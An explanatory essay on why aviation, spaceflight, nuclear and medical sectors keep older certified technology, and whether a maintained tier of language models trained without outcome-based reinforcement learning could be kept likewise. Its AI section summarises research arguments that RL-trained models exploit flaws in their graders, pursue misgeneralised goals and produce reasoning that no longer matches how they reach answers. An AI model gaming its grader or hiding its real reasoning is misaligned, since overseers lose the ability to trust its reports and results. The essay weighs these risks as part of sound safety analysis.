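# Safety-critical sectors that deliberately use older, certified technology, and whether AI without reinforcement learning could be kept the same way

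## What the four sectors do and the AI question they raise

Engineers call aviation, spaceflight, nuclear power and medicine safety-critical sectors because equipment failures there can kill people or wreck something that nobody can reach to repair. All four use some technology that is years older than what ordinary buyers can get. NASA's Perseverance rover, which first drove on Mars in March 2021, carries a RAD750 processor that dates from 2001, according to the technology news site iClarified. Much of the American reactor fleet still relies on analog controls, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2026). In January, the NRC approved the first large digital replacement of an operating plant's safety systems, at Limerick in Pennsylvania. In November 2025, airlines had to replace a recent version of a flight-control computer with an earlier one on part of the Airbus A320 family,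 a requirement that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) later renewed in *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026). In hospitals, 14% of connected medical devices run on operating systems that are no longer supported, and X-ray, MRI and other imaging machines make up 32% of those devices, according to figures in the trade magazine 24x7 from Claroty, which sells security for such devices.

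*Assurance* is documented evidence that justifies confidence that a system will behave as required. A computer may run without a fault for thirty years and still offer little assurance if nobody recorded its operating conditions, the tests it passed, or its restarts. *Certification* is a regulator's formal acceptance of that evidence for a stated use. Strictly, it is an aviation term. The NRC licenses reactors and amends the licence when a plant changes its safety systems, and the US Food and Drug Administration clears or approves medical devices, but these steps are similar enough to share one word. Acceptance applies only to the stated use, so a processor that NASA accepts for a rover can't be used in a reactor's protection system until somebody makes the case again for the reactor.

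*Capability lag* is how far a product in use trails the best available one, in years or in performance. It is usually hard to measure. Counting from 2001, the rover's processor was twenty years old when Perseverance started driving. Big Think counts from 1997, when IBM and Motorola released the commercial chip it was based on, which adds four years. For performance, JPL's *Hello Universe* (2026), a report from the NASA laboratory that is testing a successor, says the new chip is 500 times as fast as the radiation-hardened chips now in use, which are built to keep working under radiation that would disrupt an ordinary chip. That figure compares one space chip with another. Comparing the rover's processor with a phone's would give a different figure, and arguably an irrelevant one, since the phone's processor might not survive the trip. Anyone giving a figure for lag needs to say what the best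 available product is and who it is available to.

### Why old technology stays in use

People sometimes choose old equipment because there is evidence that it works. The Perseverance rover seems the clearest case. According to Big Think, its developers cared more about reliability than about power, and JPL says missions generally use years-old chips because they are hardy and reliable. The choice is made separately for each part. NASA's *Rover Components* describes the cameras that filmed the rover's landing as an optional add-on made from easily available commercial hardware. If they had failed, NASA would have lost some footage. The rover's computer is a hardened unit with an identical spare.

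Equipment may also stay in use because getting a new version approved would cost more than the new version is worth. Suppose an upgrade is worth B to the operator, costs C to buy and install, and costs A to take through approval. Without an approval step, the operator buys whenever B is larger than C, but with one, B has to be larger than C + A. The operator therefore doesn't buy an upgrade whose worth falls between C and C + A, even though it would prefer the new version and nobody thinks the old one is safer.

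*Medical device suppliers stalling NHS upgrade to Windows 11* (Digital Health News, 2025) reports that when Microsoft stopped updating Windows 10, one supplier quoted a hospital trust in Rotherham, England, £25,000 to make a three-year-old device work with Windows 11. Manufacturers who told the trust to buy new equipment cited the strict checks that the British medicines and devices regulator requires. James Rawlinson, who runs the trust's health informatics, agreed that the checks were right but called them part of an "excuse". He may be right, because a supplier that also sells the replacement has a motive to make the upgrade expensive. The £25,000 is therefore an upper limit on the cost of reapproval in this case, and the actual cost could be far lower.

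The last possibility is that nobody replaced the old technology. Gary Palmer, who chaired the hearing published as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Aging Technology, Emerging Threats* (2025), described how this happens in American hospitals. The hardware of a medical device can last 10 to 30 years, but its software goes out of date much sooner. Replacing a working machine takes money and planning, so many hospitals, especially small and rural ones, keep it long past its expected life. In his account, nobody compared the old software with the new and chose the old. The evidence for relying on such a machine also weakens over time, because people keep finding flaws in its operating system after the vendor has stopped fixing them.

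One way to tell these situations apart is to ask what each operator would do if the regulator stopped requiring evidence. An operator who chose the old product for its evidence would keep it. An operator held back by the price of approval would upgrade as soon as the budget allowed. The hospital that never got round to replacing its scanner would probably continue to use it.

Real cases are harder to classify than the test suggests. The NRC had long let reactor operators make smaller digital upgrades, so an analog panel that is still in place might be there because engineers trust it, because a licence amendment looked too expensive, or because it still works and the money went elsewhere. In the Airbus case, a regulator made the choice and the airlines had to follow it. Each sector therefore needs to be examined for whether someone chose a given piece of old equipment because of what they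 knew about it, whether reapproval made the alternative too expensive, or whether the equipment simply stayed. Only the deliberate choices are worth copying. The other two causes also keep old technology in use, as with an unpatched scanner, but only as a side effect.

### How developers train a language model

The AI question is whether people could deliberately keep using a class of AI models that is less capable than the strongest ones because its behavior is easier to vouch for. The proposal is to leave out one training method, outcome-based reinforcement learning. The effect of leaving it out would depend on how developers make language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

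The first stage is pretraining. Developers feed the model an enormous body of text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, solely to reduce the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by a large international group of experts, calls the result a base model, with general background knowledge and capabilities. According to the report, this stage often takes the most computation. A base model continues text. Given a question, it may answer or produce more questions, because lists of questions are also common in the text it learned from.

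Developers then usually tune the model, most simply on examples. People write or collect prompts with good answers, and the model learns to answer prompts by continuing the same next-token training on this small set.

In preference-based tuning, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use many such judgments to train a second model that predicts how much a person would like a given answer, then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a paper on how advanced AI could come to pursue the wrong goals, used pretraining followed by RLHF as its standard picture of how developers would build very capable systems, and named GPT-4 among the models trained with elements of this approach.

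Outcome-based reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by checking its results instead of judging its answers. The model gets a problem that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. It might make eight attempts, each with a long stretch of written reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before the final answer. If two attempts pass, training adjusts the model's parameters to make those two more probable. In the basic form of the method, each attempt has a reward R, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the adjustment goes in the direction that raises R × log p(attempt), averaged over the attempts. The reward doesn't depend on how the attempt reached its result, so a clever proof and a lucky trick that fools the checker earn the same reward. The method also uses no human-written text to define when the model is good enough.

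### The non-RL tier and its borders

A *non-RL tier* would be a maintained line of models that developers build by pretraining, with at most light tuning on examples and no outcome-based RL. "Maintained" means that somebody would keep producing, testing and fixing these models, so that they don't end up like the forgotten scanner. The definition is clear for the simplest models but quickly becomes hard to apply beyond them.

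Preference-based tuning is the first difficulty. It is reinforcement learning and goes beyond tuning on examples, so the strict definition excludes it. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a LessWrong forum essay that comes close to arguing for such a tier, would allow it. The essay accepts RLHF and other tuning for helpfulness as long as it does not dramatically raise what the model can do. It objects to "open-ended RL", which rewards a model for solving hard problems. One commenter asked why RLHF should be safe if open-ended RL is not, since both reward whole answers. The author replied that RLHF mostly gets a model to use what it already knows, and that planning ahead helps far more with solving a complex problem than with writing a paragraph somebody will like. This is a difference of degree, so a rule based on it would require measuring how much capability a given round of tuning adds.

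Data can also carry the results of RL into a model that never went through it. The post *Pre-training vs Reinforcement Learning* proposes doing this deliberately. A developer pretrains a model on text written before language models, plus some human-written examples, and then uses RL to turn it into a strong reasoning model. The developer collects that model's successful transcripts, removes those that are deceptive or right for the wrong reasons, adds the rest to the pretraining data and pretrains again. The final model technically meets the definition because it was trained only to predict text, but some of that text was selected for its outcomes.

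In the basic method, when R is only 1 or 0, the RL adjustment amounts to imitating the successful attempts and ignoring the failures. So a developer who samples answers from a model, keeps the correct ones and tunes the model on them has carried out a round of outcome-based RL, even if they call it training on examples. A workable definition of AI without RL would have to cover where the examples came from. Even then, RL would have some influence, because the web now holds a great deal of text written by RL-trained models.

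Software built around a language model can call it repeatedly, have it reason step by step and give it access to search or other tools. The essay accepts such systems as long as the model inside is a simple one. They belong to the tier because its definition concerns only training. But another commenter pointed out that a prompt telling a smart enough model to keep pursuing a goal with its tools is enough to make it an agent. A product can therefore use a model from the tier and still behave in the way the tier is meant to avoid.

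### Why some researchers want such a tier, and why it would lag

The main worry is that RL makes models more *agentic*, meaning more disposed and able to pursue goals over many steps by taking actions. According to the essay, a model that learns from human text has little pressure to exceed human ability. It is never trained to plan ahead, and when it reasons in steps, it does so in language that people can read. If the same model is rewarded for final results, the essay argues, planning and strategy help it earn reward, its written reasoning may no longer match the process that produces its answers, and its abilities no longer have a natural reason to level off at human level. The essay ranks RL on real-world tasks as the most dangerous, RL on hard mathematics as less dangerous, and plain language modeling as the least dangerous.

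Other writers also distrust RL, but for different reasons. *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, another post in the same debate, argues that a model trained with RL looks for flaws in its grader, so a reliable grader would have to be much smarter than the model, and nobody can build one for the most advanced models. The post also describes a pretrained model as a simulation of human behavior that is "already agentic", which suggests that leaving out RL lowers the risk without removing it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that RL easily produces the wrong goal, either because the reward failed to capture what people wanted or because the model learned a goal that matched the reward in training but differs from it elsewhere. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that would lack both affordances (the means to act on the world) and goal-directedness, and that could serve as a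 guardrail around more agentic systems. Developing this new kind of system is a much more ambitious research program than leaving RL out of a language model's training.

One commenter on the essay disagreed with this reasoning. For any given level of ability, the commenter preferred a weaker text generator with RL-trained written reasoning, because more of the thinking would then happen in words that people can inspect. The essay's author replied that the level of ability is the wrong thing to hold fixed, and that the first duty is to keep it below what is dangerous. The commenter is comparing two models of equal ability, while the author is comparing two courses for the field, one of which leads to more capable models. The commenter's comparison is more useful to someone who thinks strong models will arrive anyway.

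Both sides assumed that RL works, so a tier without it would lag behind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. A non-RL model could still use some of these, such as spending more computation on each answer, but not outcome-based RL, and the size of the resulting gap would have to be measured. The rover's RAD750 processor fell behind over years in which missions flew it and engineers recorded how it performed. A new non-RL model would be behind on the day of its release and have no such record, so the first evidence for it would have to come from tests and from how its developers made it.

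## Setting a safety target and the evidence needed to meet it

A test can count as evidence of safety only after someone has decided how rarely the product may fail. Aviation regulators set a numerical limit based on how severe the failure would be.

### From severity to a number

Aviation's best-known safety number is a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion hours, for each failure condition that could cause a fatal accident. A failure condition is a state such as losing control of pitch, whichever part caused it. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the limit comes from an objective of less than one accident in 10 million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, for all of an aircraft's systems together. The federation assumes that a typical large aircraft has 100 such conditions and divides the allowance equally among them. The 100 and the equal shares are both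 rough assumptions, so the figure is best read as a budget.

EASA uses the same figure. Its guidance makes 10⁻⁹ per flight hour the upper limit for a catastrophic failure condition and allows less severe conditions to be more likely, according to the training firm Sassofia (2024). According to another Sassofia (2024) post, this means the condition is not expected to occur in the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of the type. A low probability isn't enough by itself, though. Under *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), an older circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, designers also had to assume that single parts would fail in flight, and the aircraft still had to be able to land safely.

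Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, check whether the target is sensible by considering a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. If a system just meets the target, the probability that it ever fails catastrophically in that fleet is about 0.1. This implies roughly 100 million flight hours, or nine hours a day for each aircraft. By the same arithmetic, if all 100 conditions only just met the target, the fleet could expect about ten fatal accidents from system failures, so a target that is very strict for one system is much less strict for the whole aircraft.

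The form of a safety target depends on how the system is used. Flight controls work continuously, so a failure rate per hour suits them. A reactor's protection system acts only when something goes wrong, so engineers give it a probability of failure on demand. For the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, the original requirement was 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 10,000 demands.

### How long a clean run has to be

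Software failure can be given a probability even though a program that fails on some input will normally fail on it every time. Littlewood (2000) explains in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the uncertainty lies in when such an input will next arrive. A flight computer might carry a fault for ten years before a particular combination of weather, load and pilot's commands triggers it.

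Suppose that a product fails at a constant rate of p per hour, and that its past makes no difference to the next hour. The probability that it gets through one hour is 1 − p. The probability that it gets through T hours is (1 − p)^T, which for small p is very close to e^(−pT). Now somebody runs it for T hours and sees no failure. If the true rate were p, a clean run that long would have had probability e^(−pT), and if the rate were worse than p, the probability would be smaller still. To claim with confidence C that the rate is below p, the tester needs a run long enough to bring that probability down to 1 − C:

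e^(−pT) = 1 − C, so T = −ln(1 − C)/p

For 99% confidence, −ln(0.01) is about 4.6, so the tester needs 4.6/p hours. For 95% it is 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean hours for 95% | Clean hours for 99% | One copy running nonstop, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ per hour | 30,000 | 46,000 | about 5 years |
| 10⁻⁶ per hour | 3 million | 4.6 million | about 525 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | about 525,000 years |

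The "99%" means that a product whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass such a test only one time in a hundred. Ten copies running at once could complete the 10⁻⁴ test in about six months. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft would take about 1,400 years to fly 4.6 billion hours. The same formula works for demands, so 46,000 demands without a failure support a claim of 10⁻⁴ failures per demand.

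If the product fails once, the tester uses the probability of seeing one failure or none in T hours at a failure rate of p per hour, which is e^(−pT)(1 + pT). Setting that to 1% gives a pT of about 6.6. A 46,000-hour run with one failure therefore supports a rate of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, and showing 10⁻⁴ would take about 66,000 hours with no second failure. Littlewood and Strigini treat the rate as uncertain and update a belief about it. The belief has two parameters, a and b, which act like failures and hours already observed. After x failures in t hours, the expected rate is (a + x)/(b + t). An observer who starts with almost no opinion (a = 1, b = 0) expects a rate of 1/t after a clean run and 2/t after one failure, so a single failure doubles the estimate.

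All of this assumes that the fault stays in the product. Engineers will usually want to fix it, and then the earlier hours were logged on a different version of the product.

### Why testing alone falls short

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli looked for ways around the billion-hour problem and found none that worked. The most obvious is to test many copies at once. For a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a 10-hour mission, they calculate that even 10,000 copies would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure, and fault-tolerant computers are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

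Another way is to debug the program and extrapolate the improvement. In one reanalyzed experiment, six stages of debugging cut a program's failures from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, reaching the aviation target would require removing 23 bugs, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Bugs that cause frequent failures turn up early, so each later one takes longer to find and removing it improves the program less.

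Testing faster than real time helps with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a month and testers can check ten inputs a second, testing would take only 16 days. Flight control software receives ten or more inputs every second in normal use, so this approach would save little time.

The last way is redundancy. Three teams write the same program separately, and a voting mechanism takes the majority answer. If each version fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together at a rate of around 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. But nobody can check independence at that level. If the real rate of joint failures were 10⁻⁷ per hour, a team could test for 100 years and probably never see one. Independence did not hold where researchers could check it. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far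 more coincident errors than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini explain why this can happen even when the teams work separately. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

### What other evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini accept several other kinds of evidence and consider how strong each one is. One is a developer's track record. If all n products made with a method have succeeded, and the observer started with no opinion about the method, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Nine successes out of nine give 10/11, which is useful to know but leaves about a 9% chance that the tenth product misses its target, nowhere near one in a billion. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the proof may contain an error, or the specification may omit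 something about the real world. Simple designs and small changes to trusted ones also raise confidence.

Combining the evidence helps less than one might expect. To believe in a median time to failure of a million hours after only a thousand hours of testing, an observer essentially has to believe it before the test begins. The paper concludes that even if engineers built a system this reliable, they wouldn't know it until the system had been used a great deal.

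That leaves two options, and the first is to certify software without estimating its failure rate. DO-178, the aviation industry's guidance on flight software, sets no numerical requirement for software error rates, on the grounds that no available method could estimate them with enough confidence. Developers instead follow prescribed practices, whose rigor depends on the software's design assurance level. Littlewood and Strigini criticized this as requiring a very low failure probability and then accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification".

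The other is to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability better than 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. At Sizewell B, Littlewood reports, the experts agreed that the evidence did not support even the 10⁻⁴ requirement but did support 10⁻³, and a second look at the plant's safety case found that 10⁻³ was enough. The plant also had a much simpler hard-wired backup. Littlewood shows how such a pair could justify a strong reliability claim. Suppose the complex system fails on one demand in 10,000, and there is a 1% chance that the simple one has any design fault. If the complex system's failures are independent of whether the simple one has a fault, the pair fails at most once in a million demands, even on the pessimistic assumption that a faulty backup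 always fails when the main system does. Engineers could make this claim without testing a million demands, and the independence it assumes is more plausible than independence between two programs' failures.

Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) describe opposite lessons that people have drawn from these papers. Some engineers want to drop probabilities for software entirely, while others defend DO-178 as it stands on the grounds that 10⁻⁹ can't be measured. Littlewood and Strigini reply that any dispute over which practices are better is about how often the resulting systems will fail, so it needs probabilities anyway. They also deny having set a fixed limit such as 10⁻⁴. By then, cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt shifted to whether the simulation was realistic and could recognize a wrong answer.

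Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a company that only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. Service records also give the optimists some support. Littlewood accepts that recent civil aircraft have borne out the safety claims made before they flew, but the Ariane 5 rocket was a disaster even though its engineers were no less competent. The 1993 papers seem right that measuring a rate of one failure in a billion hours isn't feasible, but they are a poor argument against measuring where the target is 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴.

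### Service history and the familiar processor

Engineers use service history, the record of past operation, as evidence of reliability. Older technology has an advantage here because airlines and power plants have run it for far longer than any laboratory could, while a new product has no service history. By the formula above, 46 million failure-free hours support, with 99% confidence, a claim that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, before any testing.

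Bate, Conmy and McDermid, in *Generating Evidence for Certification of Modern Processors for use in Safety-Critical Systems*, explain that under British defence standards, engineers can use operating experience to learn about a processor's design flaws, but assessors find it credible only if it comes from a similar system. They give this as one reason why the same type of processor appears in many different safety-critical systems. An engineer designing a new flight computer can draw on a chip's record in an older flight computer, but a billion hours in office PCs would help much less. Reusing the older chip also adds hours to its record, which makes it an easier choice next time.

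A record also gives engineers a list of known faults. In *Use of Modern Processors in Safety-Critical Applications*, Bate, Conmy and colleagues (2001) say it was reasonable to assume that users had found and documented most of the design flaws in older, widely used chips such as Motorola's 68020. Designers could then work around the flaws even if the manufacturer never fixed them. Bate and colleagues are less hopeful about newer chips, which are more complex. They compare a Motorola chip of 1979, with 68,000 transistors, to Intel's Pentium III of 1999, with 28 million. They acknowledge that transistor counts exaggerate the difference in complexity, because much of a modern chip is repetitive memory. But a chip may also come out in several variants a year, each with slightly different flaws. Intel's Pentium was already in wide use when people discovered that its arithmetic unit made errors.

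Older processors are also easier to analyze. They run instructions one at a time and in order, so an engineer can calculate a program's longest possible running time by adding up the times of its instructions. Modern processors reorder instructions, guess which will come next, and keep recent data in a small fast memory. An engineer who ignores these features may overestimate that time a hundredfold. Modeling them requires design details that manufacturers often don't supply, and the York group found errors in the manuals.

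A company could commission its own simple processor instead. Bate and colleagues think this would improve the design evidence but weaken the service evidence, since nobody has used the chip yet. They suggest first running it alongside different processors in a redundant system, so that it accumulates operating hours while the others limit the harm if it fails. The Boeing 777's flight controls already used different types of processor in each computing channel, though the purpose was to protect against shared faults.

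Keeping the old chip is not necessarily safer. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the old computers used in some space missions have little memory and speed, so programmers must economize on both, and that faster computers would arguably allow more use of modern programming methods. The old chip may be more reliable but make the software written for it less reliable, and judging which effect is larger requires a model of both.

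### When a record stops counting

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a typical case in which a company wants to use an operating system in a safety-critical product and has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure of the function it cares about. By the formula, this is far more than the company needs. But Ladkin and Littlewood say the formula usually won't apply, because it assumes that failure can be defined, the operating environment is known and the product hasn't changed.

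The environment causes the most trouble. For the statistics to hold, the new use must present inputs with the same distribution as the old one. For example, a particular combination of inputs may switch some software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. If that combination never occurred in the old use but sometimes occurs in the new one, the software will fail in a way that its record did not show. Conditions outside the inputs matter too. The developers of one program assured its assessors that it did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

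"Identical" is much stricter than the "similar" that assessors accept in the York account, and there is no agreed measure of how similar two uses of a program are. The difference is easier to accept if a record's two uses, documenting flaws and estimating a failure rate, are kept separate. A documented flaw is worth knowing about in almost any system that contains the chip. A failure rate depends on both the chip and its surroundings, and Bate and colleagues warn against applying a record from room temperature to extreme heat or cold. The best reply to the objection is to choose functions whose environment people can describe. A reactor protection system can start from the same state at each demand, read a few measurements over a short period, and reset. Testers can simulate such demands realistically, and they ran about 46,000 of them on the Sizewell B software after it was licensed. They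 can't do this for an operating system that runs for months and takes in everything around it.

Failures also have to be recorded. Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect detection, including of failures hidden by other failures. A wrong reading that a pilot noticed and ignored is more likely to be missed than a crash. If users report only one failure in ten, a record of 46,000 hours with no reports shows only that reported failures are rarer than 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the true rate could be ten times higher. Engineers could correct for this with a good estimate of the reporting rate, but they would need another source of information about unreported failures.

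People need to agree on what counts as a failure before anyone can report one. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) says that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a claim of dependability has to be explicit. A tester can check whether a shutdown signal arrives within two seconds, but a language model's written advice is harder to score, which makes the method harder to apply to AI models.

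The last objection is that a fix may add a new fault, and the history before the fix places no limit on how bad that fault could be. Littlewood therefore considers it conservative to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free hours since the repair. One reply is that a small change to a well-understood product shouldn't invalidate its whole record. Littlewood and Strigini accept this when the parts interact simply enough for engineers to show that the change affected nothing else. They are more doubtful about software, where fixes to some large systems eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

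In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would show up only about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing one of these adds almost nothing to reliability and, on the conservative rule, sets the clean-hour count back to zero.

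## Approving flight software and changing it afterwards

Regulators rely on the guidance in DO-178C for flight software, instead of a measured failure rate. The American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published the current edition in 2011. The FAA and EASA accept it as one way to show that software meets their rules. The law doesn't require it, but most developers of airliner software follow it.

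### From hazard to code

Before anyone writes a program, engineers list the aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped or, often worse, did the wrong thing. A failed reading light is a nuisance, but an elevator (the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down) that moves by itself could break up the aircraft. The worst plausible effect determines the software's design assurance level. Engineers can sometimes justify a lower level for one part if an independent part would catch its failure.

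The level determines how many of DO-178C's objectives the developers must meet, and how many of those must be checked by someone other than the author.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independent checks | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision, both ways |
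| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No set amount |

The number of objectives is a poor guide to how much work a level requires. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but one of them is the strictest form of coverage testing, which can take months on a large program.

Next, the developers write high-level requirements for the software and refine them until a programmer could write the code without asking anything further. They also keep a record that links each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code to a requirement. They must remove or justify any code that has no requirement. The record is tedious to maintain, but when someone wants to change a requirement years later, it shows which code and tests the change affects.

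Testers then write tests from the requirements, not from the code. The tests include ordinary inputs and abnormal ones, such as a sensor value outside its possible range. While the tests run, a tool records which parts of the code they execute, a measure called structural coverage. If the tests never reach a block of code, the developers have to find out whether the testers missed a case, the requirements have a gap, or the block shouldn't be there.

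### Four tests instead of eight

Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome while the others stay the same.

Spoilers are panels that rise from the wing after landing to reduce its lift. The software might be required to open them when the pilot has armed them (A) and either the left wheels (B) or the right wheels (C) are on the ground, which makes the decision "A and (B or C)". Three yes-or-no conditions have eight possible combinations, but MC/DC can be met with four tests.

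| Test | A: armed | B: left wheels down | C: right wheels down | Spoilers open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A but have different outcomes, so A affects the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. A decision with n separate conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests, compared with 1,024.

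Level B requires only that the tests make the decision come out true once and false once, so tests 1 and 2 would be enough. If a programmer forgot the right wheels and wrote "A and B", the code would pass both, and only test 4 would expose the mistake.

MC/DC can miss errors too, because it measures only what the tests have exercised. Suppose the programmer wrote "exactly one of B and C" where the requirement was "B or C". All four tests would still pass, but the spoilers would stay shut whenever both sets of wheels were on the ground, as they are at the end of most landings. Sixteen different rules for three conditions give the same results on these four tests, and only one of them is right. The instruction to write tests from the requirements protects against this error, since a tester who reads "either set of wheels" would probably try both sets together.

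Independent reviewers check the requirements, the code and the test results. The FAA or its delegates, many of whom work for the manufacturer, usually audit the project at several stages. These checks are meant to show that the program does what its requirements describe. If the engineers got the requirements wrong, the software can meet every objective and still be dangerous.

### Why multicore processors came late

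A flight computer must also produce its answers on time, and this requirement delayed the use of multicore processors, chips with several processing units (cores) that run programs simultaneously. The cores share the path to memory and often a store of recent data, so one core may have to wait while another uses them, a delay engineers call interference.

Suppose a program takes 4 milliseconds when it runs alone and must finish within 10. It reads memory 60,000 times, and in the worst case each read waits for one 50-nanosecond read from each of three other cores. The waiting adds 60,000 × 150 nanoseconds, or 9 milliseconds, so the program could take 13 milliseconds and miss its deadline. Tests might never show this, because the worst case depends on all four cores reading memory at the same moments. An engineer who must plan for the worst case can count on only 4/13 of each core's normal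 speed, so four cores together guarantee about 1.2 times the work of one running alone.

For years the simplest way to prevent interference between programs on a multicore chip was to switch off all the cores except one. Certification authorities published a position paper on using more than one core in 2014 and revised it in 2016. EASA turned the paper into formal guidance, AMC 20-193, in 2022, and the FAA issued a matching circular in 2024. Under this guidance, an applicant has to fix and document the chip's settings, find the channels through which programs can interfere, and show how the design prevents or limits the interference. It must also show that the programs together stay within the chip's capacity, and that each meets its deadline with the others running. Finally, it has to plan for failures inside the chip, for instance by adding an external monitor.

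An applicant that can prove strong separation between programs may verify each one alone. Otherwise it has to test them together, and a change to one program can mean reviewing the timing evidence for all the others again. By the time the FAA issued its circular, multicore chips had been standard in office computers for well over a decade. The delay came partly from the physics of shared memory and partly from the lack of an agreed method for making the safety argument.

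### What a change sets off

To change the software on an aircraft already in service, a developer starts with an impact analysis. Engineers follow the links from the changed requirement to the code and tests, look for other functions that use the same data, and decide how much of the evidence they must produce again. They repeat the affected reviews and tests and submit the result for approval. Airlines then install the new version on each aircraft.

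Much of this effort is the same for a small change as for a large one. Suppose a round of retesting and approval costs $2 million however many fixes it covers, and each fix costs another $50,000. Ten fixes would cost $20.5 million if released separately, but $2.5 million if released together. Developers therefore have a strong reason to save up fixes for an occasional large release. As a result, known minor faults stay in the fleet longer, and when a new release has a problem, engineers have to consider ten changes as possible causes.

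Companies rarely publish what it cost them to get a flight computer approved. Installation costs are easier to find, because the FAA estimates them when it orders a change. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), which covers the A320 change of November 2025, estimates three hours of labor at $85 an hour, or $255 per aircraft and $140,250 for about 550 American aircraft. The agency had no data on the price of parts, and the estimate leaves out cancelled flights and everything Airbus spent. The figure is a reasonable estimate of what it costs to install approved software, but it is nearly useless for estimating the cost of getting software approved.

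### How a new aircraft keeps an old approval

A manufacturer can avoid some of the cost by changing an approved aircraft instead of designing a new one. A regulator approves a design by issuing a type certificate. The certification basis is the list of rules the design had to meet, including the dated version of each. The US rule on such changes is 14 CFR 21.101, often called the changed-product rule.

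By default, a change and every area it affects must meet the rules in force on the day the manufacturer applies, but the exceptions are broad. If the FAA finds that a change is not significant, the manufacturer can use older rules, though none older than those in the existing certification basis. The FAA treats a change as significant if the general configuration or the principles of construction change, or if the assumptions behind the original approval no longer hold. Even for a significant change, older rules can still apply to areas that the change doesn't affect, and to affected areas where meeting the new rule would not materially improve safety or would be impractical.

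There is a good case for recertifying only the parts that a change affects. A wing structure with decades of safe flight behind it doesn't become weaker when the cockpit gets new displays, and making the manufacturer recertify it would take up engineers' time and might discourage useful upgrades. But somebody must assess how far the effects of a change extend, and the manufacturer, which knows the most about this, also gains the most from keeping that assessment narrow.

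### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. In March 2017 it approved the 737-8, the first MAX model, as an amendment to the same type certificate. Boeing had launched the MAX in 2011 in response to the Airbus A320neo, which had more efficient engines than earlier A320s. Airlines that already flew 737s wanted an aircraft that their pilots could move to without costly training. According to the House transportation committee's September 2020 report, Boeing had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

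Boeing mounted the new, larger engines further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To make the MAX handle like its predecessor, Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down in those conditions. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail each time it activated, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The software relied on one sensor at a time and could activate again after the pilot had corrected it. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

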